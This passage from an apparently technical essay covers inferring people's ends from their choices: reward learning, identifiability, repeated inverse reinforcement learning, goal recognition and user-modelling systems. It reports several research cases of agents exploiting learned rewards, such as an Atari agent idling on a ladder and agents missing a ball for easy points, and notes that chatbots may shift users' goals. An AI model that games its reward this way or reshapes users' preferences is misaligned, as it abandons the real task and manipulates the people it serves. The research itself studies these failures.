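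Marklund and Van Roy also tried the method in a simulation. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares and for people who follow the model exactly, and far more than one engineering team is likely to supply.

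### Reading value as reward

Many systems that learn from people's choices assume that people choose by partial return. Marklund and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and the vegetables, worked out what happens if people instead choose by bootstrapped return and each comparison in the data is between single steps from the same starting state.

Suppose one step leads from s₀ to x and another from s₀ to y. In this version of the model, rewards belong to states, so the person scores the two steps as r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y). Because r(s₀) cancels, her choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). Standard reward learning models the same choice using a difference in reward, r̂(x) − r̂(y), where r̂ is the learned reward function. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two differences equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain, then r̂ equals V plus a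 constant, which means the method has learned the value function instead of the reward.

Choosing one of several patches for the same codebase has this form, since the codebase is the shared start and each patch leads to a different new version. In the rescue example, the patched drone had a value of 5 and the faulty one had a value of 3, but neither had any reward of its own. Standard reward learning applied to Ana's choices would wrongly give the patched drone 2 more reward of its own than the faulty one. More choices of the same kind would only increase the confidence in that estimate.

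Longer records improve matters somewhat. Marklund and colleagues note that the learned function then becomes a mixture of reward and value.

### Comparisons that would help

Comparing unfinished work with finished work is more informative, because finished work leaves nothing to anticipate. Suppose the patched drone is about to set out, and this situation is worth 5 to Ana. The same drone back without having found anybody is worth 0, and the faulty drone back after finding the climber is worth 10 for the record as a whole. If she cared about the patch for itself, its reward would count in both of the first two situations, so it couldn't explain why she prefers the first. The gap of 5 must come from anticipating that the drone might find someone.

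Ana could also compare two finished searches that both failed, one with each drone. If she has no preference, the patch was only a means. This resembles the cut-link test, but Ana can look at two searches in which the patch made no difference instead of having to imagine that it never makes one.

Another approach is to have a person compare different routes to the same unfinished state. Her estimate of what that state will lead to is then the same for both routes and cancels out. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, this sped up learning, especially when the differences in anticipated value were large.

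At least some comparisons should be between records that begin from different states. Otherwise the freedom described in the previous section can remain, however long the records are. For any potential Φ, we can add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ and subtract Φ from V. The additions along a record sum to Φ at its last state minus Φ at its first state, s₀. The change in V cancels the Φ at the last state, so the record's score changes by −Φ(s₀). This doesn't affect comparisons between records that share s₀. A person who gets a reward of 2 from adopting the patch and feels a loss of 2 when the search ends would therefore answer every question about such records as Ana does. To distinguish that person from Ana, an observer needs a record that begins with the patch already installed.

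*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories because several models of choice then agree, at least when the trajectories share a start and an end and the result of every move is certain. But asking about finished work makes it harder to learn which step deserves the credit. If Ana prefers one finished drone to another and they differ by two hundred patches, we learn little from her preference about any one patch.

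An observer can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge records by partial return or by the quality of decisions, and their answers moved towards the model they had learned. Rewording the question also helped, though less reliably. The training didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because people were tired.

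A restricted system can't make the most useful of these comparisons, because its records contain equations, loads and code, and end before anyone searches for a climber. Developers who wanted it to tell means from ends would have to show it some of the human consequences they had meant to keep out.

### Getting stuck on a means

Marklund and colleagues devised a three-state example to show that it can be disastrous for a system to value the same steps that its users value.

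The system spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of entering an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a reward of M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. A mathematician might similarly go a long time without an idea, then prove a tedious lemma, and then prove a theorem.

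Let M be 20 and ε be 1/50. A system that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step. In general, it earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

Now suppose the system's designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. The table shows the average reward per step for each course of action.

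| Course of action | True reward | Mistaken reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving on to the goal | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

The system stays in the intermediate state permanently, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. The mistake looks small compared with a goal worth 20, but an even smaller one would have been enough, because any reward above about 0.39 keeps the system there.

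Standard reward learning from single steps would make a much bigger mistake. The intermediate state's value is about 18.3 higher than the common state's, and the goal's is about 19.6 higher. The two figures are close because the intermediate state is one step from the goal. The learned rewards would differ by the same amounts. On the scale of this example, even a reward function that is 92% true reward and 8% value would trap the system.

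Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem because a system gains nothing by staying in a valuable state, whereas a system that treats value as reward collects it again at every step it stays there.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: highly rewarding states that the system can't visit often, and states of high value but low reward that it can visit without limit. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient learns to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer, and finally no longer needs the therapist. A system that counts each short success as an end in itself could do best by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Technical work can also have both features, since a program can pass intermediate tests every day but a team ships the finished product only once.

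### Evidence from Atari games

Beyond the three-state example, Marklund and colleagues cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success. In Private Eye, an agent paced left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to make the arrest.

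These cases are weaker evidence about human choices than their resemblance to the three-state example suggests. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a program supplied the preferences by comparing game scores, so no person was anticipating anything. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards could be exploited where their timing was imprecise. This imprecision could assign reward to the ladder even if nobody valued it.

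The experiments with human feedback by Ibarz and colleagues fit the argument better. In Pong and Breakout, annotators gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, and the resulting reward function sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. The researchers had told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators apparently rewarded good play anyway.

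Marklund and colleagues prove that a slight mixture of value and reward leads to the worst outcome, but their theorem applies only to the three-state example. They expect similar failures in many complex environments, though they haven't proved this. They also think their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

The damage also depends on how capable the system is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, including one learned from choices between partial trajectories. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the system's competence. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and an incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

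Their argument concerns a fixed objective, but developers can keep updating theirs. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the learned reward function. When feedback continued during training, annotators could mark down bad behavior as soon as it became common. That is encouraging, but whether continued feedback helps depends on what people compare. In the three-state example, unlimited single-step comparisons still produce the value function, so collecting more of them wouldn't get the system out of the intermediate state. Somebody would have to compare a long stay there with a full trip to the goal and back.

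## What a sequence of different tasks adds

An observer who can't question people can sometimes wait for their circumstances to change. Suppose the system offers Dina and Emil a second lemma like the first, after both have learned that the last step from such lemmas to the theorem fails. State A no longer leads to state G. Dina now values adoption at 0, because she wanted the lemma only for the theorem, while Emil still values it at 9. If the rival project is worth 8, Dina takes the rival and Emil adopts the lemma.

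After the step fails, the observer can also distinguish other people who used to make the same choices. Before the discovery, the observer knew only that R(A) + 0.9 × R(G) = 9. Afterwards, the value of adoption is R(A) alone, and the observer can estimate it from the rival projects each person turns down. Someone who values the second lemma at 4.5 must give the theorem a reward of (9 − 4.5) / 0.9 = 5. The person who dreads the theorem values the second lemma at 18, so their reward for the theorem is (9 − 18) / 0.9 = −10.

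Changing how much the future counts can also distinguish Dina's aims from Emil's. Suppose the lemma does lead to the theorem, but the funder may now cancel the project after any step, so a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one. The value of adoption to Dina falls from 9 to 5, while its value to Emil stays at 9.

An observer who confuses Dina with Emil can rely on predictions about her only until something changes, and the change can be tiny. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward function inferred under one discount factor may fail under another, even if the two factors are nearly equal.

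### When two settings are enough

In Theorem 2, Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two people who have the same reward function but face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. The same mathematics applies to one person whose surroundings change while her aims stay the same.

The proof uses the earlier formula for the reward twice, once for each setting. Both versions must give the same reward for every option a in every state s:

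λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

The subscripts mark the setting. The observer knows everything here except the two value functions, v₁ and v₂. For a drone project with 10 states and a menu of 4 outputs in each, this gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns.

Some equations may follow from others, so having more equations than unknowns isn't enough. In any one setting, an observer can move reward from ends to means without changing any choice. Theorem 2 requires that the only change to the rewards that preserves the choices in both settings is adding the same amount to every reward. If the settings meet this condition, at most one reward function fits both sets of choices, up to that constant. If none fits, either the two people have different ends or the model of choice is wrong.

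Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that an observer can check by computer. For each option a, write down the block

[ I − γ₁P₁(a)   I − γ₂P₂(a) ]

and stack the blocks for all the options on top of one another. P₁(a) is the table of probabilities that option a leads from each state to each other state in the first setting, P₂(a) is the same table for the second, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With n states, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank 2n − 1. The rank counts the independent equations, so the drone project needs 19.

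This condition doesn't depend on the person, so an observer can work out whether two settings would separate means from ends before anyone has chosen anything. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and 5 options, all of which met the condition. Engineering tasks probably meet it less often than random ones, since a team's second task often resembles its first.

Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many settings we observe a person in. If Ana simply enjoys windy days, her choices can't reveal it, because they don't affect the wind. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function can never be fully identified when part of the state, such as the weather or a stock market, develops independently of what the person does.

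This failure may not matter for prediction. In one of their simulations, an agent crosses a grid while the wind pushes it around. After the observer had seen agents under four different wind patterns, a fifth added nothing. The inferred reward function was still wrong, but it led to the right choices under winds the observer had never seen. In general, watching a person in two settings is enough to predict their choices in a third if and only if watching them in the third would not narrow down the reward any further.

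### Settings that differ too little

Two settings can meet the rank condition and still be almost useless. Suppose the colleague's discovery lowers the chance that the lemma leads to the theorem only from 100% to 99%. Dina then values adoption at 8.91 and Emil at 9. If λ is 1 and the rival project is worth 8, she adopts such lemmas 71.3% of the time and he does 73.1% of the time. An observer with unlimited data could tell them apart, but each would need about 2,500 offers for the gap to reach twice the typical sampling error in one person's adoption rate.

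Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a more alarming case. Their two settings meet the rank condition, yet the exact opposite of the person's true reward function explains her behaviour almost perfectly in both. This happens because her choices don't affect what happens next in one setting and hardly affect it in the other, so people with opposite aims behave nearly alike. A system that learned the reversed rewards would seem to work until it reached a third setting in which choices mattered. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how far apart the settings are.

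### What a person brings to every task

So far the person's whole reward function has stayed the same while the setting changed. In ordinary work, each task also has a goal of its own. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward in task t into two parts:

total reward = θ + Rₜ

The observer knows Rₜ, the task's reward, and wants to find θ, which the person brings to every task. A self-driving car that parks neatly but boxes in the car behind has earned the task's reward but ignored the courtesy that a good driver shows on every journey.

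The constant part, θ, needn't consist of ultimate ends. Ana's dislike of long functions belongs in θ because she brings it to every project. Her wish to save climbers belongs there too if it affects her choices in every task. Finding θ would show which of a person's preferences are general, but that is only one meaning of "deep".

An observer who can choose the tasks can find θ surprisingly quickly. Suppose Ana assigns a constant reward of 0.3 to any design that a village mechanic could repair, and the observer knows only that this reward is between −1 and 1. In each task, she can keep such a design permanently or swap it for a standard one with a total reward of 0, and the observer attaches a known bonus or penalty to keeping it. She keeps the design whenever its total reward, including the bonus or penalty, is above 0.

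| Task | Known task reward | Ana's total | Her choice | Remaining range for θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Keep | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Swap | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | Keep | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | Swap | 0.25 to 0.375 |

This is a binary search. Each task sets the penalty at the middle of the remaining range, and her choice rules out half of it. After m tasks, the midpoint of the range is within 1/2ᵐ of the true figure, so seven tasks are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. Reaching accuracy ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, which means the number grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε).

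The number of states doesn't appear in that formula because Amin and colleagues assume that one demonstration shows what the person would do from every state, so the observer can run all the searches at once. An observer who sees one choice at a time has to run them separately. If a project has 10 states and one is the standard for comparison, that takes 9 × 7 = 63 choices instead of 7.

The observer can vary what each action leads to, as the colleague's discovery did for Dina and Emil, instead of adding bonuses and penalties. An earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), shows that a small number of well-chosen settings then reveals everything about the reward function except its zero point and its units. Amin and Singh regard this uncertainty as superficial, because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same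 best choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They have to exclude people who are indifferent to everything, since such people might behave in any way.

### When the observer can't choose the tasks

An engineering team won't choose its jobs to help someone study its motives. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, including the least helpful order. The system proposes a course of action for each task. If the proposal falls short of the person's best by more than ε, she counts it as a mistake and shows the system what she would have done.

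Identification can now fail. If every task is the same, the observer again sees only a single setting and will never tell Dina and Emil apart. But the system doesn't need to tell them apart to serve them, because after one demonstration it can copy what they do.

Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is limited, whatever tasks arrive. The system keeps a region of possible values for θ and acts as though the centre of the region were correct. When it makes a mistake, the person's demonstration rules out everything on one side of the centre. The system then draws a new, smaller region around what is left. The region can't shrink forever, because it always contains the true θ and the values very close to it. If θ consists of d numbers, the system makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes.

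The proof limits the number of mistakes to 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε), which is about 860 for d = 9 and ε = 0.1. The system may make far fewer, but the guarantee is of little use to a team that expects to build one drone. Amin and colleagues also show that no method can do as well on awkwardly chosen tasks as binary search does on tasks it selects itself. In the worst case, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d.

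A system can therefore become reliable without learning what someone wants. Two versions of θ may agree on every task so far, in which case the system doesn't need to know which is right. If they disagree on a later task, the system may make a mistake, and the correction will give it new information about the person.

### What an adoption record leaves out

These results rest on assumptions that a log of adopted proofs, frames and patches doesn't satisfy.

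Amin and colleagues assume that people choose the best option every time, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that their own projects had already merged. Binary search is especially vulnerable to such errors. If Ana mistakenly swaps the design in the first task, the observer concludes that θ is below zero and spends every later task searching the wrong half of the range. Asking each question several times would help, but it would require more tasks.

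The observer must also know the task reward exactly. A log may show that the team asked for a light frame, but it rarely shows how much they valued each gram saved on that job. If the observer has to infer Rₜ as well as θ, every new task brings new unknowns along with the new choices. Ana's preference for a repairable frame might be her own or that customer's. The observer therefore has to assume something about how tasks differ. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, assume that a person changes her usual rewards as little as possible to suit each task. In simulated route planning, pooling tasks under this assumption recovered the rewards more accurately than treating each task alone. The assumption is reasonable for someone crossing hilly ground to different destinations, but less so for an engineer who moves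 between employers.

Finally, a full demonstration shows what a person would do even in situations that never arose. A log shows which of four patches Ana took on Tuesday, but not what she would have done if the tests had failed. When Amin and colleagues replace full demonstrations with single runs through a task, their bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε², which is 100 when ε is 0.1. Even then, the person has to start her demonstration from the exact point where the system went wrong, which people don't do when they close a pull request without comment.

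### Three light parts and a radio

An observer with only a log can still estimate how likely each purpose is. Suppose the observer doesn't yet know that the team is building a drone and considers four purposes equally likely: raising crop yields, mountain rescue, border surveillance, and monitoring a machine with a sensor bolted to a factory wall. The first three need a drone. A team building a drone chooses a light design with probability 0.9, compared with 0.3 for a team building the fixed sensor.

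The team chooses a light frame, then a light battery tray, then a light camera mount. Each choice is three times as likely if the team is building a drone, so the odds in favour of a drone rise from 3:1 to 81:1, a probability of about 99%. The observer has learned a good deal about the plan, but each light choice is equally likely under all three drone purposes, so each purpose ends up at about 33%.

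The uncertainty starts at log₂ 4 = 2 bits and falls to 1.66 bits after the three choices. More choices of light parts could rule out the factory sensor more firmly, but the other three ends would remain equally likely, so the uncertainty could never fall below log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Next the team chooses an encrypted long-range radio. Suppose a farm team would choose one with probability 0.2, a rescue team with probability 0.5, a border team with probability 0.9 and the factory team with probability 0.2. To update, the observer multiplies each purpose's current probability by the probability that a team with that purpose would choose the radio, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

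| Purpose | Probability of a light design | Probability of the radio | At the start | After three light parts | After the radio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop yields | 0.9 | 0.2 | 25% | 33% | 12% |
| Mountain rescue | 0.9 | 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 31% |
| Border surveillance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 33% | 56% |
| Factory sensor | 0.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |

This one choice reduces the uncertainty by about 0.26 bits, to 1.40 bits. That is more than three times the reduction that any number of further light parts could produce. If the team had rejected the radio, that would also have been informative, and crop yields would now be the most likely aim, at 56%.

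The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the choices as independent once the purpose is fixed, but real choices often share a cause. If the team's chief engineer likes everything light, choosing three light parts is little more evidence of a drone than choosing one, and the probability of a drone is nearer 90% than 99%. The calculation also considers only the purposes the observer listed in advance. If the team had an unlisted purpose, such as filming weddings, the calculation would still give a high probability to one of the others.

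Border surveillance may not be Ben's ultimate end either. He might want the border contract only to embarrass his former employer. An observer could then identify the right customer from the radio, but not why Ben wants the contract. To learn why, the observer would need to see a different sort of choice, such as whether Ben still pursues the contract after his old firm withdraws.

### Variety and number

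More choices of the same kind help if people with different ends make them at slightly different rates. In the earlier example with four frames, a rescue team chose the lightest 60% of the time and a farm team 50%. If the team is a rescue team, an observer would need more than a hundred separate choices, on average, to raise the odds of rescue over farming to 10 to 1. The observer would also have to know both percentages accurately. If farm teams really choose the lightest frame 60% of the time too, the hundred choices are no evidence for rescue over farming.

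Experiments with simulated people show the same advantage for variety. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) held the number of demonstrations at 100 and compared methods of collecting them. Taking all 100 from one setting led to a worst error in new settings nearly six times as large as rotating through ten very different settings did. When the ten settings were equivalent, all the methods did about equally well, because each setting revealed the same things about the reward.

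Villin and colleagues also let the observer pick the setting that should reveal the most about what it doesn't yet know. In a set of 100 mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way were as useful as 100 taken in rotation. Many of the mazes the observer picked had no route to any goal. The simulated person wandered at random in these, so the observer learned that she had no preference among the places that weren't goals. Dina's loss of interest in the second lemma is informative in the same way.

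Their theory divides the remaining error in a new setting into two terms. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new setting but that none of the available settings can reveal, so more data from those settings does not reduce it. In the drone example, the available settings could not reveal the difference between farming and rescue until somebody offered the team a radio.

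Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested a setup closer to that of Amin and colleagues, in which each task has a known reward and all tasks share an unknown one. A simulated robot arm did tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, and the shared reward was for moving at a certain speed. When the method learned from 60,000 demonstrations of one task, the correlation between the learned reward and the true shared reward was only 0.18. When it learned from several tasks, the correlation was 0.88, even on a task it hadn't seen.

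Glazer and colleagues also trained the method on one job with five different targets, such as drawers in different places. The learned reward worked for new drawer positions but not for other jobs. Likewise, a system trained on a hundred slightly different frames may learn what the team wants from frames but not what it wants from anything else.

All these simulated people choose exactly as the method assumes, and their shared preferences are much simpler than a person's ends. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what limits an observer than about how well an observer would do with real engineers. But the limit doesn't depend on those simplifications. The variety of tasks matters more for inferring ends than the number of choices, as long as the tasks vary in ways that people with different ends would respond to differently.

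### When ends change during the record

A varied record usually takes time to build, and people may change in the meantime. Theorem 2 assumes that the same reward function guides both sets of choices. Suppose someone adopts the first lemma in March and turns down the second in June, after the colleague's discovery. This person may be Dina, who wanted the theorem all along, or someone like Emil who has grown tired of lemmas. The change of setting can't separate means from ends if the ends may have changed too.

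Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that if rewards can change at every step, the ambiguity also returns at every step. A project with 10 states and 100 steps then has 1,000 free numbers instead of 10. They propose looking for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their method works backwards from the last step, extending one reward function over as many steps as it can explain before introducing another. It always finds the smallest possible number of changes.

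That is a sensible default, since most people don't take on new aims every week. But an observer who relied on it would mistake the tired Emil for Dina, because a constant wish for the theorem explains both of his choices. The observer could guard against this by returning to the first setting. If the colleague repairs the proof in July and the person adopts a third lemma, boredom becomes a much less likely explanation for the refusal in June.

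People also change their choices because they have learned something. Ana might choose light frames for a month, see that they vibrate and blur the pictures, and switch to stiff ones. An observer who accounts for her learning can infer that she probably wanted sharp pictures from the start, and the switch is better evidence of this than either choice alone. Without accounting for it, the observer may conclude that she stopped caring about weight. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found in some small examples that a machine could infer more from a person who was still learning than from one who wasn't, but that a wrong model of the person could lead to poor inferences.

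The system that offers the outputs may help cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods treat preferences as fixed and can end up rewarding a system for influencing them. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review evidence that long use of chatbots can alter people's opinions, beliefs and goals, and they call for studies that follow users over months rather than single sessions. The work they review mostly concerns conversation, so it's unclear how far it applies to technical outputs such as frames and firmware. But these outputs can change aims without persuasion, as when the drone team came to want a supply drone. To learn what the team wanted before it used the system, an observer would need choices the team made before then.

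## How well plans and aims have been inferred from records of work

The calculation about three light parts and a radio was a simple example of plan recognition, a branch of AI research on inferring what people are doing from their actions so far. The observer starts with a library of possible goals and ways of reaching them, then looks for the goal that best explains the actions. If Ana packs a rope, a first-aid kit and the drone, a rescue would explain all three items, while a climbing trip would explain only the rope and first-aid kit, and a film shoot only the drone.

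Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition*, used probability to choose the best explanation. Their model combines a store of facts about the world with rules for building a network of linked probabilities, which the observer uses to find the most probable plans.

Kautz's *Plan Recognition* distinguishes intended recognition, where the observer can assume that people are arranging their actions to make their intentions clear, from keyhole recognition, where the observer can't assume this. An adoption log usually gives a keyhole view, because Ana picks a patch to fix a drone rather than to tell anyone about herself. But if she knows that the system learns from her choices, she may start choosing partly to teach it.

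### How long a goal can stay hidden

People with different goals often begin in the same way. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how long people can act before their goal becomes clear. In their example, travellers enter an airport hall and walk to one of two gates. The shortest route to either gate takes six steps, four forward and two to the side. If a traveller takes the four forward steps first, nobody can tell which gate they want until they turn.

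Keren and colleagues call a series of actions non-distinctive if it begins a best route to at least two goals. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such series:

wcd = max |π|, over all non-distinctive series π

Here |π| is the number of actions in π. The hall has a worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of 4, so after five steps the traveller's path is consistent with at most one gate. Some paths reveal the goal sooner, and a traveller who turns at the first step reveals it immediately.

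Suppose the quickest way to build a farm, rescue or border drone includes the stability proof, the light frame, the patch and a battery tray. The farm drone also needs a crop camera, the rescue drone a heat camera and the border drone an encrypted radio. The wcd is again 4. If a rescue team leaves the heat camera until last, an observer whose record stops after the first four steps can't tell which drone the team is building.

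The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) can't exceed the number of steps to the second most distant goal, because two routes can share at most the whole of the shorter one. This happens when one goal lies on the way to the other. For example, adopting the lemma completes Emil's route and begins Dina's, so an observer could tell them apart only by seeing who stopped, and in the original setting neither could stop.

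Keren and colleagues want goals to show early, for example so that airport staff can tell where passengers are heading. In their example, a barrier in front of the entrance makes travellers turn immediately. This cuts the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the most steps a traveller can take before their destination is clear, from 4 to 0 without making either route longer. A developer of a restricted system would want the opposite, and could try to end the record before the point where different aims would lead to different choices.

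The measure assumes that people always take a best route, that the results of their actions are certain and that the observer sees every step. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) drops the first assumption. The observer predicts a person's path to each goal from a model of how that person behaves, then counts the opening steps the paths share. The model can be a neural network trained on human behaviour, or a formula for impatience in which a reward t steps away counts 1/(1 + kt) as much as an immediate one. An accurate wcd for real people therefore requires a model of how they behave.

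*Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers cases where some steps are not observed, and counts how many steps someone can take before the observed ones reveal the goal. This is closer to the situation of someone reading an adoption log. If the rescue team buys its heat camera from a shop, the log won't include the one step that would distinguish that team from the others.

### Guessing what spreadsheet users want

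In 1993 Microsoft researchers began Lumière, a project that tried to infer what people were doing with the company's software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) defines a goal as a task or subtask that has the user's attention. The researchers therefore tried to infer users' tasks but not the reasons behind them, such as why someone wanted a spreadsheet.

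The researchers first tested whether human experts could infer people's goals by watching them work. Volunteers worked through tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The volunteers thought the advice came from an experimental help system, and the experts didn't know what tasks the volunteers had been given. The experts could identify goals, but they found it difficult and were usually unsure. Sometimes they understood a volunteer's goal only after being confused for a while.

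Volunteers took the experts' advice seriously even when it was based on a wrong guess, and often began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts then saw them using those features and grew more confident that they had guessed correctly. With practice, the experts became more careful and learned to write advice in the form "if you are trying to do x, then...".

Horvitz and colleagues used what they learned to build a network of probabilities. Its clues included a user searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity and undoing a recent action. It gave older actions less weight, since the user may have moved on. Early versions made little use of what the documents were about. In January 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of the system as the Office Assistant in Office 97.

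### From habits to current projects

Lumière's builders had to specify the possible goals in advance. Recent systems use language models, which can describe a goal that nobody listed beforehand. These systems differ considerably in how much they are designed to infer about a person's aims beyond the current task.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, tested whether an AI agent that operates a phone could fill in details that a user had left out, such as which shopping app to open, and whether it could suggest a routine task before the user asked. They used about 20,000 phone records, collected from 91 people over two months, and treated the first 80% of each person's records as history.

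In the first test, which has 775 cases, Lyu and colleagues score the agent's actions against what the user did. They penalise early mistakes more heavily, because opening the wrong app makes the later steps wrong too. One agent scored 52.9 with complete instructions but 26.6 when details were missing. Giving it an organised memory of the user's past actions raised the score to 42.3, recovering about 60% of the loss.

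Routines were harder to handle. With the memory, a different agent recognised 81% of the 215 situations that called for a suggestion, but it also made suggestions in 49 of the 100 situations that didn't. Another language model scored the suggestions at 36.3% for how well they matched what users wanted.

These preferences and routines are task criteria and habits. Trained annotators decided what counted as one, mainly by how often and how consistently it recurred, and the users didn't confirm or correct those decisions. Many of the routines were actions such as signing in to an app, setting an alarm or checking the weather. People with different aims can share such routines. For example, a farmer, a climber and a border guard might all check the weather every morning.

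Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) go further in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, inferring what people are currently working on and what concerns them. Their general user model, or GUM, is a list of statements about a person, each with a confidence score. A language model proposes statements from new evidence, looks up related statements and revises them. From a wedding invitation on the screen, for example, GUM might infer with full confidence that the user is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that the user needs a suit, since that depends on a plan the user may not have.

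The researchers tested GUM on the last 200 emails in each of 18 people's main inboxes. Each participant marked 30 statements as right or wrong, ten from GUM and the rest from two simpler versions. They marked 76% of GUM's statements as right. In a second test, GUM received the contents of five people's screens for five days, and the participants marked 79% of the sampled statements as right. Users could correct mistakes by editing, deleting or adding statements.

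Most of the published examples concern facts, habits or current projects. GUM inferred that one person was studying health and behaviour, and that another preferred to deal with messages from an adviser before anybody else's. A few go deeper, such as that someone values privacy or is unhappy at work. (The participants marked both as correct.)

Shaikh and colleagues describe GUM's confidence scores as well calibrated, which would mean that statements with a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. They measured this with the Brier score:

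Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the confidence given to a statement and the outcome (1 if the statement is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. GUM scored 0.17 on emails, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) from giving every statement a confidence of 76%. On screens it scored 0.28, much worse than the score of about 0.17 from giving every statement 79%, and worse even than the 0.25 from giving every statement 50%.

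GUM's errors came mostly from confidence scores that were too low. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to scores that are too high, since an overconfident assistant might act on a wish the user doesn't have. In the email test, participants marked every statement with the highest confidence score as right. But the screen results don't support using GUM's lower scores to decide which of its guesses to trust.

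The accuracy figures of 76% and 79% cover only the statements GUM made, so they also don't measure what it missed. A system could score 100% by making only obvious statements. One of the email statements marked as correct was that the person knew investments can lose money. GUM was about as accurate with 200 emails as with five days of screens, although the screens contained far more information. This may only be because it made riskier guesses when it had more evidence.

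### Motives and life goals

Knowing that Ana is looking for a heat camera doesn't show why she wants to find climbers. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer motives by connecting behaviours that look unrelated. A language model first lists what a person did each day. It then groups these observations, looking for patterns and tensions, and suggests a motive behind each group. Finally, it does the same with the motives from different days.

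One observation can belong to several groups. Someone who does a lot of administrative work may be taking on too much if they also volunteer for more, or putting off important work if that work sits unfinished. Zhao and colleagues allow both explanations in their model. This is sensible because both may be true, but it also means the administrative work alone hardly distinguishes between them.

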